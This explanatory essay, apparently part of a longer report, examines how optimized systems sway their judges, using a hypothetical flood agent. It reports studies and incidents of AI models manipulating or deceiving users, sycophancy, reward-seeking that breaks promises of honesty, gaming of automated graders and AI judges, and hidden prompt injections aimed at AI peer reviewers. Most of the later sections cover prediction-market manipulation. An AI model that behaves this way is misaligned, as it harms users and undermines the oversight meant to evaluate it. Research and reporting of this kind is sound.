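*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines models judged by their users, about whom a model may have a good deal of information, whereas Wen's evaluators were strangers to the models they judged. Carroll is also one of Wen's critics. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

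Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like chats, some users wanted to do something dangerous and gave a thumbs-up for encouragement, so the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In another setting, a booking tool returned errors that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to say that it had made the booking or to ask whether the user wanted to travel in such weather. In a third, users were considering something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

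Only some of these cases involve swaying the judge. The users in the therapy chats already wanted encouragement, and the model gave it to them. The travelers approved because the model had led them to believe something false, and the smokers approved because it had changed their behavior. Williams and colleagues concede that their smoking setup is unrealistic, but it is the closest of these cases to a flood agent that spends months putting its panelists in a good mood.

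Few real therapy users would reward encouragement to steal, so the researchers also tried making only a small share of the users "gameable." Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harm in that group while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It could do this even when the notes didn't identify the gullible users. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, presumably because nothing in them triggered the behavior.

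Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, hardly reduced the harm in the therapy chats, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming to have completed bookings and began steering users away from booking at all, a behaviour GPT-4o-mini was worse at spotting. In the therapy chats, the model could still become harmful by learning only from borderline conversations that had passed the veto.

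Because the users were simulated, these results don't establish how many real people would reward such behavior, but they do show that a training method can find a small group that does. Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to exploit because a model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. By that reasoning, a city that publishes its panelists' names halfway through the year gives up some of the protection of anonymity.

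### ChatGPT's agreeable week

A similar problem soon appeared in a real product. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and each change had looked beneficial alone, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

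Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users' judgment. In effect, OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied on that same approval to check the result, so the check couldn't catch weaknesses in the users' judgment.

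OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A user can press thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was good. Hindsight training against sycophancy is meant to close that gap. In experiments reported in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, but on one of the study's benchmarks it also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering," which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

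### How a small bias grows

None of this requires a model that knows it has a judge. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how little is needed. In the idealized form of RLHF, training reweights the answers that the original model would have given. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y and r(y) is its reward, the new probability is proportional to

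π₀(y) · e^(βr(y))

where β says how hard training pushes toward reward. Suppose a user has stated something false, the original model agrees 20 percent of the time, and agreement earns one point more than correction. With β = 1, the trained model agrees about 40 percent of the time. With β = 3, it agrees about 83 percent of the time. The raters' preference is the same in both cases.

More generally, training makes a behavior more common exactly when, among the original model's answers, the behavior is positively correlated with the weight e^(βr). Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for a procedure that doesn't train the model further, in which a program draws several answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If agreeable answers are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards, drawing more answers makes the output more agreeable, even though the model has formed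 no plan to please.

When the reward is a model of human preferences, Shapira and colleagues trace its bias toward agreement to raters who favor answers that agree with the user. In their computations, such tilts in reward were common and changed behavior in every configuration they tried. The GPT-4o problem therefore probably began as "inherited error," but that description understates how much training can amplify a mild preference.

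In Wen's programming experiment, the model did more than copy its evaluators' mistakes. If it had only copied them, the evaluators should have been about as good at judging its programs as before. Instead they got worse, though their habits stayed much the same. Training had selected programs with errors that those habits missed, which could happen without any intent on the model's part. The comparison with models rewarded for true correctness suggests that these gaps in the evaluators' habits caused the decline.

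AI judges can also be misled. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 records of agents doing web tasks and rewrote only the agents' stated reasoning, leaving their actions and observations unchanged. This raised the rate at which AI judges passed failed runs by up to 90 percent. Inventing signs of progress worked better than changing the style, and neither special instructions nor more computation for the judges fully solved the problem. Because the researchers did the rewriting, the experiment measures how easily the judges were misled, not whether agents learn to mislead them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports production cases in which automatic procedures for improving prompts did learn to exploit a biased AI judge, by mimicking its phrasing.

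### Models that aim for the grade

Deliberate pursuit of reward is harder to demonstrate, because a model that aims for a good grade and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. It counts a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that the model represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. This excludes models that have only learned habits that happen to score well.

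Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave each copy coding tasks it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

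The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. On trivial coding style choices, later snapshots also gave the grader more weight relative to users and leadership, while the relative weights of authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

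This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a model that aims for a high grade, at least on coding tasks with an automated grader. It doesn't show whether the model values the grade as an end or as a means to something else, and o3's users never used these snapshots. The pattern has also appeared in another model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

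An incident in July 2026 provides similar evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many OpenAI agents in a security evaluation acted mainly to learn how an automated scorer was grading them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Written reasoning is weaker evidence of intent when it comes from a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, because training rewarded only the answers. The model may produce such reasoning to justify a habit it already has. When asked to think before answering gameable users, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for them, and quite often it was openly willing to manipulate them for the users' own benefit. This looks like intent, but Williams and colleagues leave the question open.

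### Minutes, hours and months

No study discussed here followed a model that dealt with the same human judge for months before the verdict. Wen's evaluators decided within ten minutes. Williams's conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to make the behavior noticeably worse. The test-writing and loan experiments with MONA also involved only short tasks. The agents that METR studied worked for days, but they faced a program rather than a human judge.

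Longer contact would probably worsen part of the problem, for the reasons that apply to the flood agent, but it would also expose some tricks. Williams and colleagues expect users to eventually discover when a model has falsely claimed to have completed a booking, so a rating given after the departure date would penalize that lie. But if the model had talked a traveler out of the trip, the traveler would have no reason to look for the failed booking, however late the rating came.

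## Which sources of judgment stay independent under pressure?

A city that distrusts its panel could tie the flood agent's reward to a measure that flattery can't change, such as a river gauge or an official count of flooded homes. These sources have their own weaknesses, many of which have recently shown up in prediction markets such as Polymarket. A bettor who can change the source that settles a contract wins without foreseeing anything, much as the flood agent could earn a high reward without clearing a drain.

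How well a source stays independent under pressure depends on which steps between the event and the score an interested party can influence, how difficult or expensive that would be, and whether anyone would notice. Nobody has measured this on a common scale, so the entries for sealed records, statistics, courts and panels are judgments based on how such sources usually work.

| Source | What an interested party can reach | Cost of influence | Chance that someone notices |
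|---|---|---|---|
| Records sealed before the system acts | How the resolver later reads and applies them | High if several keepers hold copies | High, because anyone can compare the copies |
| Physical measurements | Conditions at the sensor; stored readings | Low for one unguarded sensor, high for a network | High if other sensors stand nearby |
| Official statistics | Survey answers; the agency's methods and staff | High for outsiders, lower for a government | Fairly high for altered figures, lower for a quiet change of method |
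| Market prices | The price itself, since anyone may trade | Low for a few seconds, high for an hour | Trades leave traces, but intent is hard to prove |
| News reports | The reporter or editor; forged quotations | Low: emails, money, threats | High if the reporter speaks up, low if the reporter gives in |
| Court rulings | The evidence; the choice of court; rarely the judge | High | Fairly high for bribery, lower for one-sided evidence |
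| Expert panels | Records, verdict and choice of judges | Low for flattery, high for bribes | Low for flattery |
| Users' ratings | The verdict, in ordinary conversation | Close to nothing | Low for one user, higher across many |
| AI judges | The text they read | Close to nothing, and an attacker can rehearse | Low unless someone checks the text against the actions |

The sealed records in the safest row are of limited use on their own. Because officials sealed them before the agent started, they can establish the standard but not whether the pumps work now. Agencies revise official statistics, so it matters which release the rule names. The first release has had the least checking, while waiting for the revised figure gives more people time to catch an error. In the lower rows, the evaluated system can easily influence any resolver that has to listen to it, or read what it wrote, in order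 to judge it.

### The reporter and the missile

Emanuel Fabian is the military correspondent of The Times of Israel. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes what happened after a bet came to depend on one of his shorter reports.

On March 10, 2026, during the war with Iran, a missile exploded in a forested area about 500 meters from homes in Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem. Fabian reported on his paper's liveblog that it had hit open ground and injured nobody, citing rescue services and video of the blast. Later that day, someone named Aviv emailed him to say that the municipality and the ambulance service had corrected their reports, and that only an interceptor fragment had fallen. Fabian replied that, from what he knew from the military, it was a warhead, and that a fragment doesn't normally cause an explosion that large.

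The next day a "Daniel" urgently asked for the same correction and promised that Fabian would gain a good source. By Thursday people were also asking by anonymous email, on Discord and on X. Fabian found that the X accounts belonged to people who gambled on Polymarket, where one contract covered whether Iran would strike Israel on March 10. The contract's rule excluded intercepted missiles even if they landed and did damage, so everyone who had bet "No" needed the explosion to have come from the debris of an intercepted missile.

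Fabian then received a forged screenshot of his exchange with Daniel, in which he appeared to confirm the interception and promise a correction. The image was soon on X, where strangers asked him if it was genuine. The forgery could have worked without any change to the article if it had convinced the people who settle the contract. Other people approached Fabian through his colleagues. A journalist at another outlet passed on an acquaintance's request to change the report. When challenged, the acquaintance admitted to having bet and offered the journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

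Shortly after midnight on March 15, someone using the name Haim gave Fabian half an hour to change his report. If the bettors lost $900,000, Haim wrote, "we will invest no less than that to finish you." If Fabian complied, he would come away with money. Further messages described his neighborhood, parents and siblings, and counted down the minutes. A caller posing as a lawyer asked about his supposed market manipulation. Fabian went to the police, left the report unchanged, and published an account of the threats. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

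The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) reports that the journalist asked himself whether to change his post, since it didn't really matter, and decided against it partly because the bettors would have made further demands. He was confident that the blast came from a warhead, but said he wouldn't usually follow up on such a minor one. The army's daily report had not mentioned a strike, so his post carried more weight than he had intended.

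Press figures for the money in the bet differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Fabian's figure of more than $14 million is the total wagered on the March 10 date, which kept growing because trading stayed open for days after the missile fell. By the Inquirer's count, only about $200,000 was at stake when March 10 ended, and bettors added another $7 million during the dispute. None of these totals measures what one person could gain by getting the report changed. Haim claimed he faced a loss of $900,000, and the largest potential winner on the other side stood to make $1.6 million.

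The price was a further temptation. Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026), a page that tracks the contract, showed "Yes" at 99.75 percent while the result was in dispute. At that price, a "No" share cost about a quarter of a cent and would have paid a dollar, so anyone who correctly bet that the reporter would yield could have made about 400 times their money. The attempt became known because Fabian refused and said so. If a reporter had quietly changed one line, the change would have looked like an ordinary correction, so clumsy and failed attempts are probably overrepresented among the known cases.

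### Buying the last ten seconds

A market price is hard to control by threatening individuals, because thousands of people help to set it. But Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) argue in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that the winnings from a bet on a price can cover the cost of manipulating it.

In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. An outside service, Chainlink, combines prices from many exchanges into the one that settles the contract. But traders keep prices on those exchanges close together, so a large order on Binance, the biggest of them, can move the combined price. If Bitcoin is just below its starting price with seconds left, someone who holds "up" contracts can buy enough Bitcoin to push it back up to that level, collect the $1 per contract,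 and let the price fall again.

The model in the paper reduces this to a few orders. Bitcoin is really worth either σ more or σ less than the starting level, with equal chances. Each ordinary order for Bitcoin comes with probability π from a trader who knows which, and otherwise from someone who buys or sells at random. A manipulator who knows nothing buys the "up" contract, watches one ordinary order arrive, and may then buy Bitcoin just before settlement. Write V for the price before that purchase, A for the price the manipulator pays, and H for the contract's chance of paying at a given price. The purchase is worthwhile when

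H(A) − H(V) > A − V

The left side is the increase in the chance of collecting a dollar, and the right side is how much the manipulator overpays for the Bitcoin. Some noise in the settlement price makes H rise gradually around the starting level instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

Dai and colleagues use σ = 1, π = 0.3 and noise of up to 0.1 in either direction for illustration. With these values, if the ordinary order was a sale, the price is −0.3 and the contract is worthless. The manipulator's purchase raises the price to about −0.03, which gives the contract a 37 percent chance of paying. That chance is worth 37 cents and costs about 27 cents. If the ordinary order was a purchase, the contract will pay anyway, so the manipulator does nothing.

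Manipulators have to limit how often they take part, because dealers who expect manipulative late purchases adjust their prices less in response to late purchases. With these numbers, the manipulator takes part only about 4 percent of the time. Ordinary bettors still lose, because dealers can't tell genuine late purchases from manipulative ones. Genuine purchases therefore also move the price less than they otherwise would, and a bettor who pays 50 cents for the "up" contract collects with probability 0.47 instead of 0.50.

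The trading records are consistent with this kind of manipulation. After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 percent relative to the period before. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the bet was still close to even. About a quarter of the price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds of the close, whereas a price change caused by real news should last. Dai and colleagues labeled the 10 percent of windows with the most one-sided final trading as manipulated. When late trading in these windows went against a side that the market had given at least a 90 percent chance, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in other windows. Over two months, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the labeled windows, while ordinary bettors lost $7.6 million.

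Some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The 821 accounts counted as manipulators because they made at least $2,000 in the labeled windows, so their profits there partly follow from the definition. Heavy late trading also accompanies real price moves, which overturn bets without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues consider whether dealers in the contracts were merely hedging. They argue that a dealer has almost nothing to hedge once a bet is nearly decided, and would have traded gradually anyway.

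A rule change provided better evidence. From August 14, 2026, after a week of using a 30-second average, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over 60 seconds. If someone lifts the price by $60 for the last ten seconds, a one-minute average rises by only $10. To move the average by the full $60, the manipulator has to push the price six times as far or hold it up for the whole minute while other traders sell, so the cost grows roughly in proportion to the length of the window. Before the switch, the late surge was about 3.3 times as large in near-even windows as in the rest. Afterward, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Traders who weren't manipulating the price would have had no reason to stop trading late in just the near-even windows. The 921 accounts that met the profit test in the 79 days before the switch made $7.4 million in labeled windows during that period.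 In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000, although only 323 of them were still trading.

Lengthening the bet also helps, because over fifteen minutes ordinary trading usually moves the price too far from its starting level for one last order to matter. The late surge for Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract was only about 7 percent. The flood council could similarly score pump tests from random dates across the year instead of one inspection in the final week. However, averaging dilutes only influence that comes in bursts, so an agent that writes up every test can still slant all of them slightly.

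### A warm thermometer and a red intersection

In two other cases, someone seems to have tampered with the record itself. Polymarket settled bets on the daily temperature in Paris using a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Users won on unexpected spikes twice in April 2026, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) reports that one unknown user won about $34,000 betting on temperatures that the market had given less than a 1 percent chance. An analytics firm found that no other station around Paris had recorded the unusual spike, according to Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets*.

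Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint with the airport police after its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). It suspects tampering but has not confirmed a culprit or a method, and the claim that someone used a hair dryer is a rumor.

The other case involves the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank that publishes a daily map of the front in Ukraine. A Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture an intersection in the town of Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025. Under the rule reproduced in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the answer was "Yes" if the map showed any part of the intersection in red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it. On the night of the deadline, somebody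 at the institute colored the intersection red. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) calls the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and says staff removed it before normal work began the next morning.

By then the contract had paid out. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that users had put $1.3 million into it and that some stood to make as much as 33,000 percent. The institute removed a researcher's name from its website on November 18, and one unnamed source said it had fired the person. It hasn't said why the edit happened, and no public evidence ties the researcher to a bet. The timing of the edit is also uncertain, since 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* places it that morning, well before the night the institute gives.

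The institute now posts a note while its staff are editing the map and another when the day's version is final. The intersection was wrongly colored red for only a few hours, but the verdict based on that coloring was permanent under the resolution rule. A rule that used only the final version would have prevented this.

### What protects a source, and how protection fails

Météo-France had its own reasons to want a correct temperature, and the institute's staff had readers who wanted a correct map. When a source has other purposes and users, somebody will usually correct its errors. But those users may care little about the one detail that decides a bet. Hardly anyone except the bettors needed to know whether a missile in a forest had been intercepted, or who held one intersection overnight. Betting also gives people a reason to attack the source. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised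 Better Information* applies Goodhart's law to this problem: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Goodell and Ugalde make a related point in *How Markets Price Reality*, that these markets attach money to public processes as well as to outcomes.

The organizations that maintain these sources did not volunteer to have them used for resolution either, so they have little reason to pay for guarding them. The institute objects to any use of its maps for betting, and so does DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). Anyone who wants to use another organization's data for resolution should ask first, and perhaps pay to protect it.

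The most obvious protection is to make the source expensive to change. This deters people with little money or motivation, but it leaves the source open to whoever has the largest budget, and the flood agent has the city's. Designers also tend to estimate how hard it is to change the event being measured, such as the weather over Paris, when an agent only needs to warm one thermometer. A record that is hard to falsify may also be just as hard to correct when it contains an honest mistake.

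Requiring several sources to agree would probably have stopped the payout on the Paris spike. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any one source and must corrupt two out of three to change the verdict, the chance of success falls to 2.8 percent. That holds only if the sources fail independently. One of the emails to Fabian attached an article from The Economic Times that quoted his own report, so the two newspapers amounted to only one source. Prices on Chainlink's many exchanges moved together because traders kept them in line. The attacker's chance also depends on the voting rule. If all three sources must agree before the answer is "Yes," an attacker who wants "No" needs to corrupt only one, and the chance of that is 27 percent.

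Keeping a judge's identity secret protects the judge. Haim's threats relied on knowing Fabian's name and family, and nobody can send such threats to a panelist whom the council will draw by lot next month. But names leak, and the public can't check an unknown judge for prejudice or a conflict of interest. An agent that can't identify its judges may also try to win over everyone who might be drawn, or make the records that any judge will read look better.

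The last protection is a stake that is small beside the cost of influence. Someone out for money will try it when

p × G > C + d × L

where p is the chance that the attempt changes the verdict, G the gain, C the cost of trying, d the chance of getting caught and L the loss that follows. With $900,000 at stake, a 1 percent chance of success is worth $9,000, which covers a great many emails. Anonymous accounts keep d low. And small stakes aren't necessarily safe, since the alleged tampering in Paris brought in only about $34,000.

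The size of the stake may not matter to an AI system in training. If the council divides every mark by a hundred, the policy that earned the most marks before still earns the most. When the panel's mark is the agent's only reward, even slight influence over the panel is worth having if seeking it loses the agent no marks. The council can change this only by deducting marks for attempts at influence, or by making those attempts use up time and money the agent needs for the drains.

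### One influencer in many places

The people who wrote to Fabian had to write each message themselves, and after a few days they lost patience and gave themselves away. An AI agent could keep writing politely for a year. Copies of it could also be running in thousands of other cities at once, and the whole group would need to discover what sways a panel only once. The Bitcoin traders had a smaller version of this advantage, because a new five-minute contract opens 288 times a day and a trick that works once can be worth repeating.

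Scale also weakens some of the protections. Drawing panelists from a pool of 500 residents helps less if the same AI has answered phone calls from all 500. If three local papers print material from three copies of one model, they will agree because they share a model, not because they reached the same conclusion independently. A copy gains nothing from influencing another copy's judges unless the developer pools their rewards, but training on many runs can still teach every copy the habits that raise reward on average. However, a habit that every copy shares leaves a pattern that can be found by comparing many cases. Dai and colleagues could see the late surge because they had some 16,000 windows to compare, and a regulator with the marks and letters from a thousand flood programs would be in a similar position.

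Experiments suggest that AI systems argue well enough to sway human judges. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. This result favors hiding judges' identities from the AI, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people, found that personal information added little. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. These methods also tended to make the models less accurate.

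Both studies measured opinions on public questions after a short conversation. Panelists may be harder to persuade than those participants if they have pump readings in front of them, or easier if they have heard from the agent for eleven months. The second study is more relevant to the council's plans because it suggests that an agent could write one report for a panel of strangers and persuade them almost as well as if it knew who they were.

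### When the judges ask an AI

Three panelists won't read a full year of inspection entries, so they will probably ask an AI model for a summary. The model then becomes the first reader of the agent's report, and such readers are easy to mislead. In the experiment on web agents, rewriting the account of an agent's actions, without changing the actions themselves, led AI judges to pass many more failed runs.

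The detection company Pangram classified about 21 percent of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated, according to *Nature*'s *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025). Some authors had anticipated AI reviewers. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) found 17 papers from 14 institutions with instructions to AI tools hidden in white or tiny type, some asking only for praise. A human reader wouldn't see these instructions, but a single one can reach every reviewer who pastes the paper into a chatbot.

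If all three panelists use the same assistant, the city has closer to one judge than three, and if the assistant runs on the same model as the flood agent, it may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Banning AI help wouldn't restore the panel's independence, because panelists who can't get through the records would rely on the agent's own summary. The council would do better to have different models read the raw pump data without the agent's commentary, and to send an engineer to test a few randomly chosen pumps.

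## How do forecasting platforms separate those who rule from those who bet?

The gamblers who threatened Fabian wanted to change a source. They could also have targeted the resolver, who reads the source and declares the answer. On forecasting platforms, the resolver may be the platform's staff, a regulated exchange, the person who wrote the question, or a crowd of people who own a certain cryptocurrency. The cryptocurrency owners have handled the most disputed money. Among the three types of resolver that use real stakes or professional staff, theirs separates judges from bettors least well.

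### Staff, exchange and author

On Metaculus, people forecast for points and sometimes for prizes, and only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They go by the resolution criteria and fine print, and ignore the background text. They can also resolve a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can tell what happened, or "annul" it if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. In both cases nobody gains or loses points. Without these options, a resolver would have to answer yes or no to a badly written question, in effect writing a new rule after the forecasts are in, when everyone already knows which rule would favor them.

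Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money, has the final say on all its markets. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), in Barron's, quotes a spokesperson who says Kalshi tries to avoid disputes by writing contracts with "provisions for all possible event scenarios." No contract can cover every scenario, so someone at Kalshi still has to decide the cases left out. Federal rules require exchanges to bar their employees, with some exceptions, from trading the contracts they list, which keeps the people who rule from betting. The company itself is less separate from the betting, because it has had an affiliated firm that trades on the exchange. Kalshi also interprets contracts that it wrote.

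Manifold, where people bet play money, barely separates the roles. Whoever creates a question rules on it and may also bet on it, although creators of subjective questions often promise not to. Moderators can correct a blatantly wrong ruling. This arrangement lets people ask questions that no staff could look up, such as whether the creator will finish a thesis by June. Traders can avoid a creator who has cheated before, so creators have reason to rule fairly as long as they would gain less from one dishonest ruling than they would lose on future questions, which is usually the case with play money. An AI agent that marks its own work once, at the end of a year, lacks this incentive because it has no future questions to lose.

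### Two challenges and a vote

In 2022, Polymarket handed disputed rulings to UMA (Universal Market Access), a system overseen by a foundation called Risk Labs, in which holders of the UMA cryptocurrency vote on what happened. According to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), outsourcing strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralized offshore system beyond the reach of American regulators. Independence from bettors was therefore not the only reason for the design.

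The procedure is called "optimistic" because it accepts a proposed answer unless someone will risk money to contradict it. Polymarket gives these steps for its international platform:

| Step | Who acts | Usual money and time |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | A proposer states the outcome | $750 bond |
| First challenge | Anyone who disagrees | An equal bond, within two hours |
| Second proposal | A proposer states the outcome again | Another bond and another two hours |
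| Second challenge | Anyone who disagrees | An equal bond |
| Debate | Anyone with evidence, on UMA's Discord server | 24 to 48 hours |
| Vote | Token holders, one vote per token | About 48 hours |

If nobody challenges the first proposal, the market settles in about two hours and the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond, which discourages guessing. With a $750 bond and a reward of, say, $5, proposing would be profitable on average only for someone more than 99.3 percent sure of being right, since 5p has to exceed 750(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right.

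The same bond does little to discourage a large bettor from challenging a correct answer. Suppose a bettor's shares would pay $100,000 if the ruling went the other way. Even if losing the vote meant losing both counter-bonds, the bettor would break even on average with a 1.5 percent chance of success. The challenger also gains several more days of trading.

Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21 percent of its markets triggered a vote over twelve months, but those markets are large. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes* cites a Bloomberg count of 230 contracts settled by vote in April 2026, which together had more than $1 billion in trading.

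### Why it pays to guess the majority

UMA has no answer key. To reward good voting, it takes part of the stake of those who voted with the losing side and gives it to those who voted with the winners. Suppose a voter gains g by siding with the majority and loses l by opposing it, and thinks there is a probability m that the majority will say yes. Voting yes is then better than voting no by

(2m − 1)(g + l)

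which is positive whenever m is above one half. The probability that yes is *true* doesn't appear. A voter who is 90 percent sure that the answer is no, but 70 percent sure that most others will say yes, does better by voting yes.

The design relies on the truth being the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. If every voter expects the others to report who really won an election, reporting it is also the best guess about how the majority will vote. This becomes less reliable when the facts or the rule are unclear, because voters then need another clue to what the rest will do, and they can get one from the loudest or largest voter. If a voter with 10 percent of the votes is certain to vote yes, the no side needs about 56 percent of the remaining votes to win. With 25 percent committed to yes, it needs two thirds.

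Devor describes a market in which this seems to have happened. About $12 million in contracts depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. On March 29 the price of "Yes" rose to 96.5 percent without any new reports of a call. A UMA voter with roughly a tenth of the vote had announced on Discord that they would vote "Yes." Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken in March. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved "No."

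Polymarket's rules let it publish such clarifications if they don't change the fundamental intent of a question, and voters are supposed to consider them. Voters are still officially free to decide either way, but one who wants to be in the majority will treat the company's statement as the best available clue to how others will vote. Polymarket therefore came close to deciding the outcome itself, even though it had handed that decision to voters.

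The episode also suggests that a large voter could profit without winning the vote. Because trading continues, the voter could buy "Yes," announce a "Yes" vote, and sell to people who buy in response. Devor's reporting doesn't show that this voter did so, but a system that lets judges trade while they deliberate has no good way to rule it out.

A bet on the outcome also changes the voter's calculation. If the voter would collect B from a "Yes" ruling, and their own vote raises its chance by d, they do better to vote yes whenever

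(2m − 1)(g + l) + dB > 0

If m = 0.4 and g + l = $1,000, opposing the likely majority costs the voter $200 on average. A voter with $100,000 at stake on "Yes" would still come out ahead if the vote raised the chance of "Yes" by more than 0.2 percentage points. A small holder's vote won't raise it that much, but the vote of one of the ten largest holders easily could.

### Who was voting

In May 2026 two news outlets used public blockchain records to match votes against bets. According to Chepkova's summary, the Wall Street Journal found that at least 60 percent of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and that in roughly one dispute in five at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. It also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. Bloomberg found a similar concentration over a longer period. It examined more than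 6,400 addresses that had voted over three years, and nine of them accounted for half the total vote, according to BitcoinWorld's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*.

Devor's figure for conflicts is much higher. In a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters resolved over four months, 36 had voters with active bets on that market, and every one of those voters voted for the side they had bet on.

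Chance can't explain the difference between 20 percent and 72 percent, because a sample of 50 with 36 hits is compatible with a true rate between about 58 and 83 percent. Devor's more recent period doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputed markets in the first months of 2026, and 72 percent of those would be over 800. *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026) gives the Journal's own count as more than 300 disputes over a year. The papers were probably counting different things. The Journal may have required stronger evidence before linking a voting wallet to a betting account, or its total may have included disputes that ended after one challenge and never reached a vote. Both rates could be too low, because a careful voter can bet from a wallet that nobody has connected to them.

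Neither rate measures how much these voters affected the results. A market counts among the 36 even if only one voter had ten dollars on it. Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Devor that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all." That may be true of the vote counts, but it doesn't account for any influence those voters had through what they said on Discord before the others voted. The share of all votes in each market cast by people with money on the result would be more useful, but neither newspaper's published findings include it.

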